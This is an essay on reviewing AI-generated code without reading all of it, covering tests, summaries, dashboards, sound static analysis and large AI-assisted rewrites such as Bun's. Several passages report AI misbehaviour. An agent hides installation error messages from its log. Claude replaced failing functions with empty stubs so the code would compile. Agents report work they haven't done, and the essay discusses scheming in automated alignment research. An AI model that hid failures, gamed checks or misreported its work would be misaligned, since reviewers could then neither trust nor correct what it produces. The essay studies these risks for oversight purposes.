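# Reviewing AI work through summaries, tests, dashboards and layered views: how it works and where it fails

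## What it means to review work without reading all of it

Reviewing work means deciding whether to accept it. In software, one programmer has usually read another's change line by line before it joins the rest of the code. AI systems now produce code, research and documents faster than people can read them, so reviewers increasingly judge this work by something smaller, such as a test result, a summary, a dashboard or a sample. In AI safety, the wider problem is called scalable oversight. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, states that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

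In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had to review a single change of about 22,000 lines, most of it written by Claude, to the code it uses for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Sozai's *Vibe coding in prod* transcribes a talk about the change by Erik Schluntz, an Anthropic researcher who works on AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. His team did not read every line. They spent days working out the requirements and guiding Claude, and they kept most of the change to parts of the program that nothing else depends on. People closely read the parts that others would later build on, according to Don's write-up of the talk, *How to Vibe Code in Production Without Breaking Everything*. For the rest, the team ran stress tests to see whether the system stayed stable, and designed it so that a person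 could tell from the inputs and outputs whether the result was right. The system also ran entirely offline, which removed most security concerns.

Don says the team ended up as confident in this change as in any other, with a tiny fraction of the usual effort. This is the team's own estimate, and they would have been just as confident if the change had contained an error that nobody noticed.

Schluntz argued more broadly that managers have always worked like this. A chief technology officer who cannot follow a specialist's code can still write tests that the finished product must pass. A product manager can check the work by using the product. A chief executive with no training in accounting can check a few key figures and slices of the data to build trust in the accounts. Each finds what he called "an abstraction layer that you can verify" without knowing what lies underneath, much as programmers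 trust compilers without reading the machine instructions they produce. He made one exception for technical debt, meaning shortcuts in code that work today but make later changes harder, because he knew of no good way to measure it other than reading the code.

### How much there is to read

The best figures on code volume come from Meta, where programmers call a proposed change a "diff". Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of significant lines per diff landed by a person rose 105.9% in a year. The number of diffs per developer per month rose 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Together, the two increases would put each developer's monthly output at about 3.1 times what it was, though the two measures may not cover exactly the same diffs. Over the same year, the share of diffs reviewed within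 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Houck (2026) repeats these figures in *What are code reviews even for?* and adds that the median change grew by 64% in data from DX, a firm that studies developer productivity, which suggests that Meta is not a special case.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a steeper rise, with its typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. For September, TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) put Claude's share above 90% and the rise in output at 45-fold. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates productivity gains. Lines are still a reasonable unit for measuring review work, because a reader has to get through them whether or not they are useful.

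Single changes have grown too. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged a complete rewrite of Bun, the widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs. Claude had produced the rewrite in 11 days, and it added 1,009,272 lines. Someone reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would finish Schluntz's 22,000 lines in about four days and Sumner's million in about 175. To review the rewrite, Sumner relied on a very large test suite and on separate copies of Claude used only to find faults, and he read a lot of the new code alongside the original (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*).

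Reviewing work without reading all of it should be compared with what reviewers actually did before, which was often not careful reading. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says that many changes "get skims rather than deep reads". Before the company put an automated reviewer on nearly every change, 16% of changes drew substantive comments; afterwards 54% did. A machine may comment more readily than a busy colleague, but Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, so the skims were probably missing a good deal. The programmer Willison (2026) goes further, arguing that looking over every line was never the most effective way to validate a change.

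Someone can therefore review work without reading all of it. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, expects line-by-line reading to disappear for a lot of code, but expects review to remain, meaning "someone deciding what ships and being answerable for it". He also points out that review does more than catch mistakes. When Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments in 2013, only 14% concerned defects, and the others did things like share context or suggest a better approach. Those uses matter to a team, but anyone who has to accept or reject the work first needs to know whether the reviewer would find out if it contained an important error.

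### Views, records and reviewers

A **high-level view** is anything smaller than the work itself that a person inspects to judge the work. The **full record** is every file in the work, plus a log of every action the AI took and every result its tools returned. It includes the log because some errors show up only there. For example, if an agent deletes a failing test, the remaining files may look fine, but the log shows the deletion.

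A **non-expert reviewer** is someone who must accept or reject work they could not have produced or fully checked themselves. The term is relative to the work, so an excellent accountant is a non-expert when reviewing a payment program. Schluntz's team had the expertise but lacked the time to read 22,000 lines, and they could still open any file that looked suspicious and understand it. A non-expert cannot use the full record this way and must rely on the view or on someone else's help.

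Schluntz advised people with no technical background against building a business from scratch on AI-written code, because they would not know which questions to ask. Many are doing it anyway. Lovable's platform lets people who are not developers build and release software, and by May 2026 that software was serving more than 600 million sessions a month, according to Anthropic's *How Lovable vibecodes production software at scale* (2026). That figure counts visits, not builders, but it means that many people now use programs whose makers may be unable to read the code.

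### The kinds of view, in one example

Suppose the owner of an online shop, who cannot program, asks an AI agent to rewrite the shop's refund system. By morning the agent has changed fourteen files and left a log of 900 actions. It has also made one mistake. When a customer used a discount code, the new system refunds the item's list price instead of the price the customer paid. Someone buys a £40 pan and a £60 pan with 20% off, pays £80, and returns the £60 pan. The system refunds £60 instead of £48. If the customer returns both pans, the shop refunds £100 for an £80 order.

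The owner could review this work in several ways. They differ in what they leave out and in who or what the owner relies on to confirm that the rest is fine.

She might run an **acceptance test**, a check of what the finished system does without looking at how it works inside. She buys a pan, returns it, and sees that the refund is correct. The test doesn't cover the kinds of order she didn't try, so she has to assume they behave like the one she did. If she had happened to use a discount code, she would have caught the mistake in minutes.

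A **specification** states what the work must do, but not how. It can omit things its writer forgot or leave them vague. Hers might contain the rule "refund the price of the item", where "price" could mean either number. The writer is therefore responsible for getting the rules right, and a separate check, perhaps a test or a mathematical proof, is needed to show that the code follows them.

A **summary** is a shorter text that selects from the full record and rewords it. Suppose a second AI model summarises the fourteen files in half a page and includes the remark that refund amounts "now come from the product catalogue". That remark describes the mistake, but to notice it the owner would have to know that the catalogue holds list prices and also think of discounts. What the summary leaves out depends entirely on the second model's judgement.

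The agent will usually also supply a **work report**, its own account of what it did and achieved. It might report that it rewrote the refund system, that partial returns are handled, and that all tests pass. A work report can look just like the summary, but the agent that did the work is the one vouching that nothing important was left out. Even an honest agent can be wrong about this. If it never considered discount codes, it won't mention them in its report.

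A **dashboard** displays a few measurements or status signals that represent the state of a larger system. The shop's dashboard tracks refunds per day, time to payment and complaints. All three stay green because customers who receive £12 too much seldom complain. A dashboard shows only what someone chose to measure, and the person responsible for that choice may have made it years before the rewrite.

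A **layered view** starts with an overview and lets the reviewer open more detail in steps, down to the full record. The owner sees three boxes, for who qualifies, how much they get and how the money reaches them. Inside the second box she finds the formula in ordinary words, then a worked example, then the code. The view leaves nothing out, but most of it stays closed, and she is trusting the label on any box she hasn't opened.

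Finally, a **spot check** means reading part of the work in full to judge the whole. The owner pays a programmer for an afternoon, long enough to read three of the fourteen files. If the mistake is in one file, three files picked at random will miss it 11 times out of 14. How the three are chosen determines what the owner can conclude about the other eleven. A random choice lets the owner calculate the chance of missing the mistake, but if the agent recommends which files to read, the owner is again relying on the agent's word.

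People combine these methods freely. Schluntz's team used stress tests and checks on outputs as acceptance tests. For the spot check, experts deliberately chose the parts that mattered most to them, and the team read those closely.

### Two mistakes and the silent error

A reviewer can accept bad work or reject good work. The owner accepts bad work if she sees a green dashboard and lets the new system run. She would reject good work if the agent had got everything right but a bank holiday delayed some payments, the time-to-payment gauge turned red, and she switched back to the old system. The first mistake costs her about £12 per discounted return until somebody notices. With the second, she loses the rewrite. Being stricter or more lenient with the same view mostly trades one mistake for the other, and she needs a more informative view to reduce both. How strict she should be depends on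 the stakes. According to Osmani, how quickly people can stop reading depends on how much it takes to check work nobody read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. One overpaid refund is a nuisance, but it might be impossible to get the money back from a thousand customers.

A made-up example shows how much a clean result lowers the risk of an important error. Suppose one rewrite in ten contains such an error, and the view reveals half of those errors but raises a false alarm on 5% of the good rewrites. Out of 1,000 rewrites, 100 contain an error, and 50 of these look clean. Of the 900 good ones, 855 look clean. When the owner sees a clean result, the chance of an important error is therefore 50 in 905, or about 5.5%, down from 10% before she looked. If the view missed only 5 of the 100 errors, the risk would fall to about 0.6%. Eliminating the false alarms would let her keep some good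 rewrites but would barely change the risk.

The 50 that slip through contain **silent errors**, which leave no trace in the view the reviewer sees. Whether an error is silent depends on the view. The discount mistake is silent on the dashboard and in a test without a discount code, but it leaves a trace in the summary. If the owner overlooks that trace, the failure is in recognising the error, not in the view.

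Sumner merged his rewrite of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust only after every test passed on all six platforms, but it still introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and stopped working. The team has since fixed them all. One came from a line that both performed an action and checked its result. In Zig, that line ran in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler removes such checks from the version users receive, and it removed the action too. The developers' own version therefore worked, while a feature that refreshes a page during editing broke for some users. The old and new lines look almost the same, so a careful reader could easily have missed the difference too.

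A **sound view** never shows "no error" when the work contains an error of the kind it covers. Rust's compiler comes close to this for one kind of error. In ordinary Rust code, it rejects any program that would use a piece of memory after giving it up, which is largely why Sumner chose the language. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over part of the responsibility for preventing such errors. The compiler accepted the line with the vanishing job because it doesn't check for that kind of error, and it would also accept a refund system that pays back the list price.

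## The argument for high-level review and what it assumes

Schluntz's team accepted 22,000 lines on the strength of stress tests and a partial reading, and felt as confident as usual. People who review this way seldom spell out why it should be safe. Their case needs four premises:

1. An error that matters would show in the view.
2. The view is correct, so nothing went wrong between the work and what the reviewer sees.
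3. The reviewer would notice the error in the view and understand it.
4. The errors that still slip through are rare, or someone finds and repairs them before they do much harm.

If all four hold, approving work on the view is nearly as safe as reading all of it.

The reviewer finds out about an error only if the first three premises all hold for it, so small weaknesses in each compound. Suppose a correct view would show 90% of important errors, the view is correct in 90% of those cases, and the reviewer notices 90% of the errors then visible. The reviewer catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of important errors, and the argument relies on the fourth premise for the other 27%. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many errors a full reading would have caught.

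### Errors that leave the view unchanged

The shop owner tests her new system by returning a £60 pan bought at full price, and it refunds £60. A correct system would do the same, but so would a faulty one that ignores discounts. Even an expert payments engineer couldn't tell from this test which one she has.

The same limit applies to every view, and the proof is short. Write V(w) for the view that a piece of work w produces. A reviewer who uses only the view follows some rule D, which takes a view and returns "accept" or "reject". Now suppose that good work g and bad work b produce the same view:

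V(g) = V(b), and therefore D(V(g)) = D(V(b)).

The rule gets the same input both times, so the reviewer accepts both pieces of work or rejects both. Intelligence, experience and patience can improve D, but they can't make it distinguish identical inputs. Tossing a coin doesn't help either. A reviewer who accepts work with this view with probability p accepts the bad work with probability p and rejects the good work with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

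Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general version for any evaluator of AI systems, human or automated. He shows that if an evaluator can't tell certain inputs apart, anything it computes from what it perceives must be the same for all of them. He also points out that a passing result doesn't show whether the evaluator could distinguish inputs finely enough for the task, just as the owner's successful refund didn't show her that she had tried the wrong kind of order.

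This is a serious objection to the first premise, but the proof covers only what happens when good and bad work look alike, not how often they do, and the owner can change the view. One test with a discount code distinguishes the two systems. A second test at full price doesn't help, and neither does asking a colleague to look at the first result. Mahran states that when there are several observers, an extra monitor sharpens the evaluation only if it distinguishes two cases that none of the existing monitors can tell apart.

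But the owner would have to think of discounts to run that test. A view guaranteed to show every error of a certain kind, including errors nobody thought to look for, would answer the objection better.

### Sound views and false alarms

Computer scientists have built views with this guarantee. Many are based on **abstract interpretation**, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving facts about a program from a simplified picture of what it does.

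Let E be the set of all works that contain a given kind of error. A view is sound for E if every work it shows as "no error" is outside E, and complete for E if it shows "no error" for every work outside E. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* uses the same two words for methods of reasoning about programs. An unsound method can pass an incorrect program, and an incomplete one can raise a **false alarm**, a warning about an error that can't happen. Either property is trivial to get alone with a useless view, since one that always reports an error is sound and one that always shows "no error" is complete.

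Abstract interpretation achieves soundness by calculating with sets of values. At each point in a program, a variable has a set S of values it could take across all possible runs. S is usually too complicated to work out, so the analyser computes a simpler set A that is guaranteed to contain S. If a dangerous value lies outside A, it also lies outside S, so no run can produce it.

The simplest choice for A is an interval. Suppose a program reads a number x between 0 and 10 and then divides by x − 20. Subtracting 20 from both ends of [0, 10] gives [−20, −10]. Zero isn't in that interval, so the division is safe in every run, even though x could take far more values than anyone could test. If the program divides by x − 7 instead, the interval is [−7, 3], which contains zero, and the analyser raises an alarm. This alarm is real, because the program fails when x is 7, although tests with x at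 0, 5 and 10 would all pass.

Now suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the program divides by x·x + 1. The naive rule for multiplying intervals takes the smallest and largest products of their endpoints, which here are −1 and 1. So x·x gets the interval [−1, 1], and x·x + 1 gets [0, 2]. Because that interval contains zero, the analyser warns of a division by zero. The warning is false, since a square is never negative and x·x + 1 is therefore never below 1. It occurs because the naive rule treats the two factors as independent, so it includes −1 times 1 even though both factors are the same x.

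A special rule for squares would give [1, 2] and remove this alarm. Designers can add many such rules, but they can't remove every false alarm in every program. Results from the 1930s by Church, Gödel and Turing imply that no mechanical method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will go wrong. Every automatic tool must therefore fail on some programs, and Cousot lists three ways it can do so: never finishing, missing errors, or raising false alarms. A sound tool misses no errors, so if it also always finishes, it must raise false alarms on some programs.

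Whether people can use the tool in practice depends on how many false alarms it raises. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, and someone would have to investigate each one.

Astrée avoids most of this by specialising. The school's researchers began building it in 2001 for control software written in C, and built in knowledge of the calculations that such software performs, including digital filters. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of a table and producing a number too large to store. In November 2003 it analysed the Airbus A340's main flight control software, 132,000 lines long, in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. It raised no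 false alarms and proved that the program contained no run-time errors. Airbus was using it on the A380's flight control software by the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft first flew.

*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by Souyris and Delmas, describes a less smooth case, in which Airbus engineers applied the tool to another control program, of about 200,000 lines. The first run took about six hours and produced 467 alarms. Adjusting some general settings left 327. Many of these came from one widely used function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the case the engineers examined, the entries were always more than 1 apart, so the difference could never be zero, but Astrée could not establish this because it was analysing all the positions in the table at once. The engineers set it to analyse each position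 separately, and the total fell to 11. At least one of those alarms was genuine, because the program tried to store 3,090,427,953 in a place that holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647. "A non-expert user from industry" eventually got the false alarms down to zero.

That user wasn't an expert in the theory of static analysis, but was a software engineer who could read the code and trace each alarm back through it. The shop owner couldn't have done this, but she could have used the final result, with no alarms left. A sound view is most valuable to a non-expert when no alarms remain.

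Astrée clearly supports the first premise. For the errors it covers, bad work can never produce the "no error" view, so the proof about identical views does not undermine the premise. Miné and Delmas report that certification authorities have recognised sound static analysis as a reliable way to certify aircraft software. When they wrote, industry had adopted it for programs that do one thing at a time, but not yet for programs whose parts run concurrently. The guarantee is also narrow. Souyris and Delmas note that proving flight software has no run-time errors does not prove it is safe. Similarly, a program that refunds £60 instead of £48 could pass the analysis, because that mistake is not a run-time error.

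Most abstractions, the simplified pictures that programmers rely on, come with no such guarantee. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that all non-trivial abstractions are "leaky", meaning that the details they hide sometimes affect the user anyway. One of his examples is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. The underlying network loses some pieces of messages and delivers others out of order. TCP checks what arrives and has missing pieces sent again, so programs can act as if the network were reliable. But messages still won't arrive if the cable is cut, and everything becomes very slow if the network is overloaded.

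Another of his examples is SQL, a language in which people describe the data they want and leave the database to work out how to fetch it. Two requests can mean the same thing, yet one can take thousands of times longer than the other. A sound proof that both return the same data would not cover how long each request takes, and Cousot gives execution time as an example of what such proofs leave out. A sound view can therefore still leak, because its guarantee covers only one stated kind of error. The first premise holds only if the view covers the errors that matter, and someone has to judge whether it does.

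### Mistakes in making the view

Even a well-chosen view can be wrong. After the rewrite, the owner's dashboard might still be connected to the old refund system and stay green whatever the new one does. Sound analysers have this weakness too. Souyris and Delmas say that fine-tuning Astrée is sound provided users give it only true facts about the program's environment. If an engineer states that a sensor never reads above 40 when it sometimes does, the analyser may report that the aircraft's software is free of errors it has.

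High-level review is more worrying when the agent under review produces part of the view. AI agents sometimes report work they haven't done, and they can also influence views they don't write. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs software while a person judges it by the log. When an installation fails, the agent can discard the error message before it reaches the log. The log then looks clean, and the person can't tell whether anything failed.

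A common way to train AI models is to have people compare two attempts and reward the model for the kind they prefer. Lang and colleagues work out what happens when those people see only part of what the model did. Let G be the true value of an attempt, and G_obs the value a person expects it to have after seeing the log. The gap between the two is the person's overestimate. Training pushes the model to raise G_obs. Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one is worth 0. If the person thinks a clean log means success 80% of the time, a failed installation has a G_obs of 8 when the error is hidden and 0 when it is visible, so the model learns to hide the error message.

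They prove that this holds beyond the one example. If the same events always produce the same log, and training on G_obs leads to behaviour that isn't truly the best available, then the model makes its work look better than it is, accepts a worse real result to make a good impression, or both. The theorem assumes that people judge sensibly given what they see, so it applies even to careful evaluators.

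The best reply is to have someone or something other than the agent make the view. The owner can have someone else connect the dashboard, and the person judging the installation can start the software and see whether it runs. Mahran shows that a model that controls one channel can hide only what the channels outside its influence also fail to distinguish, provided that the evaluator compares them. A tool that makes views can also earn trust through repeated use. Programmers trust their compilers partly because compiling millions of other programs has given faults a chance to appear. A summary written for a single change has no such history. For training, Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what the person could and couldn't see. In some cases this recovers the person's true preferences, but in others no amount of feedback can determine them.

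### Noticing an error that shows

The remark about the product catalogue in the owner's summary described the mistake correctly. But if she didn't see what it implied, summaries of a correct system and of the faulty one would have meant the same to her. The proof about identical views then applies to her understanding of the summaries rather than to their text. A more capable reviewer would help here, because the text of the two summaries differs.

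Spolsky saw the same difficulty in tools that hide details from programmers. When such a tool fails to hide them, only someone who understands them can work out what went wrong. Abstractions, he wrote, "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning", and a non-expert reviewer hasn't done that learning.

Defenders of high-level review can answer that experts who read everything also miss many errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about scientific publishing, describes an experiment with reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

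Reviewers also disagree about what is wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess nearly 3,000 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers, most of them published in *Nature Communications*. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points the first had raised. Some of that is a difference in taste, since a criticism needn't concern an error. But about a quarter of the points raised by AI reviewers appeared in no human review, and some of those were correct and important. The paper also cites two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

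Errors therefore get into print. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers. The checker flagged an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021. Human experts examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263. If that rate holds for all the flagged mistakes, the average NeurIPS 2025 paper has nearly five real mistakes that its reviewers missed or let pass, though many will be minor.

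These figures make high-level review look better. If full reading finds a third of the major errors, a reviewer will find just as many with a view that shows half of them, provided the reviewer notices two-thirds of those shown. Volunteers reviewing a medical paper may be less thorough than engineers checking a payment system, so the one-third rate may not apply to all expert reading. Still, anyone who rejects a view because it misses errors should say how many the alternative would have caught.

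However, additional readers can catch errors that one reader misses in the full work, but not errors that are silent in a summary when the summary is all they read. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems read the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. If the errors had been silent in a summary and the systems had read only that summary, they would have caught none. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Even in the full text, readers can spot an omission only if they know what should be there. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors by flagging more.

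### Errors that people find later

No kind of review catches everything, so most fields rely on finding some errors afterwards. The 19 regressions in Sumner's rewrite of Bun got past every test, and the team then found and fixed them. This works only if an error causes a symptom, the symptom reaches someone who can trace it, and the damage in the meantime is bearable. The refund mistake causes bearable damage, but the owner is slow to learn of it because overpaid customers keep quiet. An error in flight software could cause a crash, which is a good reason to get a proof before take-off.

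Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that some research also lacks a safe way to find its errors later. Their subject is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Under one prominent plan, AI agents would do a growing share of this research, and each generation would help assess the next. This work would produce an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, but argue that the estimate could still be confidently wrong.

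Their argument starts from the premise that nobody can safely put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system. There are no clear criteria for that judgement, and people make systematic mistakes in it. Other sciences have had the same trouble. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Their mistake did little harm in the decades before better evidence arrived. In alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake, and the release itself might be catastrophic.

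Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that the remaining errors would be rare. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice, so the ones that remain are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. The installation agent learned to hide its error messages under the same pressure. Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Ten papers that support the same conclusion may also share one false assumption, which would make them much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

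One reply is that parts of alignment research do have safe feedback. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, so a failed fix can be detected before release. But the paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research, and it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. It therefore answers the objection only for errors that reviewers can already see clearly.

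Another reply is that researchers can learn from weaker systems before the stakes rise. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment was often easy to catch in 2026, because models often stated their intentions in their written reasoning or did something obviously deceptive. They doubt that methods tested on such models will keep working on models that surpass people. If they are right, a good record of catching errors so far is little evidence that reviewers will catch them in those more capable models, where it matters most.

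Their objection has much less force for ordinary software, where people can usually undo a bad release. It applies to any work whose first visible failure would be too harmful to accept. For such work, the fourth premise offers almost no protection, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first three. To test how far those three can be relied on, Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts tasks that are hard for them to judge but easy for an expert, trying different review methods, and using the expert's answers to count the errors each method misses.

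## Interfaces and acceptance tests

The owner of the online shop has never read her payment provider's code. Her system sends an order number and an amount, and the provider sends back a confirmation or a refusal. Those messages and the rules about them form an **interface**, which is everything a programmer needs to know to use a component. As long as the component follows the rules, its user can ignore how it works.

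The computer scientist David Parnas explained how to divide a program this way in his 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. His example was a small indexing program that takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. The obvious way to split the work is by step, with one module to read the lines, one to make the versions, one to sort and one to print. All four modules then use the same tables in memory, so each programmer must know how the tables are laid out. If someone later packs the characters more tightly, every module has to change.

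Parnas proposed listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and hiding each one inside its own module, an approach he called **information hiding**. In his second design, one module stores the lines, and other modules can access them only by calling its functions, for example to get the third character of the second word of line five. The module's programmer can therefore change how the lines are stored in memory without having to tell the other programmers.

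It also gives a reviewer a natural place to check the work. An acceptance test can ask for that third character and compare the answer with the correct one. The test still works if a colleague or an AI agent replaces everything behind the interface. But in Parnas's scheme, at least one person understood each module because they had written it. If an agent writes a module and nobody reads it, the test also has to make up for the lack of a person who understands it.

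### Why programmers stopped reading machine code

Compilers are a good precedent for trusting output that nobody reads. A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. In his talk, Schluntz recalled that early compiler users often read those instructions to check them, until programs grew too large. He suggested that the same is happening with AI-written code.

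Programmers had good reasons to stop checking the compiler's output. C has a written standard that defines, for most programs, what counts as a correct translation. Compilers are also deterministic, so the same compiler with the same settings always turns the same program into the same instructions. If one person reports a fault, someone else can reproduce it, and a program that worked yesterday will compile the same way today.

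The third reason is that millions of people use the same few compilers. Suppose a fault shows up in one use in a million. A thousand tests would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. After ten million independent uses, the chance that nobody has run into it is about 1 in 22,000.

Even so, programmers never trusted compilers completely. They tested the compiled program, which gave them a chance to catch any compiler error that affected it. For the most critical aircraft software, certification rules still require developers to account for machine code they can't trace back to the source.

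In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah looked for bugs that all this use had missed. They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs without constructions whose meaning the C standard leaves open. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong.

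In three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One widely distributed version of GCC, a leading free compiler, mistranslated a two-variable comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255. The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs, since a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. The suites had not left large areas of the compilers unused. Adding 10,000 random programs to them raised the share of compiler code that the tests ran by less than one percentage point.

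Csmith was much less successful at finding errors in CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. The researchers found errors in parts that the proof didn't cover. But by early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing the version then in development, and it was the only compiler they tested in which they had found no mistranslations.

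Compilers therefore earned their trust without being free of errors. The errors that survived were mostly ones that ordinary programs seldom trigger.

### How far an AI model resembles a compiler

The comparison is weakest on the language definition. The Utah researchers could call a compiler's output wrong because the C standard defined what the program meant. No standard defines which price the shop owner means by "refund the price of the item", so unless she specifies it, two agents could both follow her words and build systems that refund different amounts.

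AI models also tend to produce different code when given the same request twice, so a good result yesterday is weaker evidence about today's. Programmers usually keep the code an AI model writes and build on it, whereas with C they keep the source and regenerate the machine code whenever they like. These differences matter less when checking one finished program. Once an agent has written the refund system, that system can be as deterministic as any other, and its test results are just as informative.

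Millions of people may use the same model, but each gets a different program, so only the shop's own customers can run into the faults in its refund system. The owner can learn something from other users about how often the model makes mistakes, but she can't learn from them which mistakes are in her own system.

So Schluntz's comparison doesn't fit the shop well. It fits much better when an agent translates an existing, heavily used program into another language, because the old program shows what the new one should do and many people will run the result. Two of the largest AI coding projects of 2026 were translations like this.

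### Two rewrites that nobody read in full

Sumner's port of Bun to Rust had an unusually good acceptance test. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped.

Posting as Jarred on the forum Hacker News, he said that the merge deleted no test files and removed no checks from existing tests. It did change one kind of test, which fed Bun 25,000 levels of nested data and passed only if Bun ran out of memory space and reported an error. The Rust version needed less space per level and could handle that depth, so the old test would have failed because of an improvement. He raised the depth to 200,000.

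Sumner also directed much of his reading at the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried it on three files before having Claude translate all 1,448. Two more copies of Claude then reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences between the old code and the new.

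In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed memory that the library would still use a moment later. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing copy of Claude spotted the problem.

Watching the process exposed a different kind of failure. When Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts to compile, it replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the code would compile but not do its job. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

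Most of the 19 regressions that still got through came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, if a file in a text format that uses two bytes per character had a stray byte at the end, the old Bun ignored it and the new one crashed.

Another regression came from a temporary value that Claude left in place. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit. No test was large enough to reveal this, but a comment next to the value described it as a placeholder, so a person who read that line would have had good reason to ask about it.

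After the merge, the team began feeding Bun's parsers automatically generated input around the clock. About 100 billion runs led to roughly 15 proposed fixes. Bun also gained a very large number of users, which the shop lacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on the Rust version since June. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Sumner reports that it starts faster on Linux, but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release, so the 19 regressions don't mean that Bun became less reliable for users.

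GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, moved its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. The runtime is the program that runs GitHub's coding agents and connects them to tools and AI models. The Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub led the move over about 14.5 weeks, and agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists automated testing and human review among the methods.

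The agents' work arrived in 128 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they are merged. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, adds that the existing end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system, ran against the replacement code throughout. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the work, according to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*. If something broke after a release, the engineers could therefore check the few recently replaced components first instead of the whole rewrite. Sumner had decided against working in stages because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

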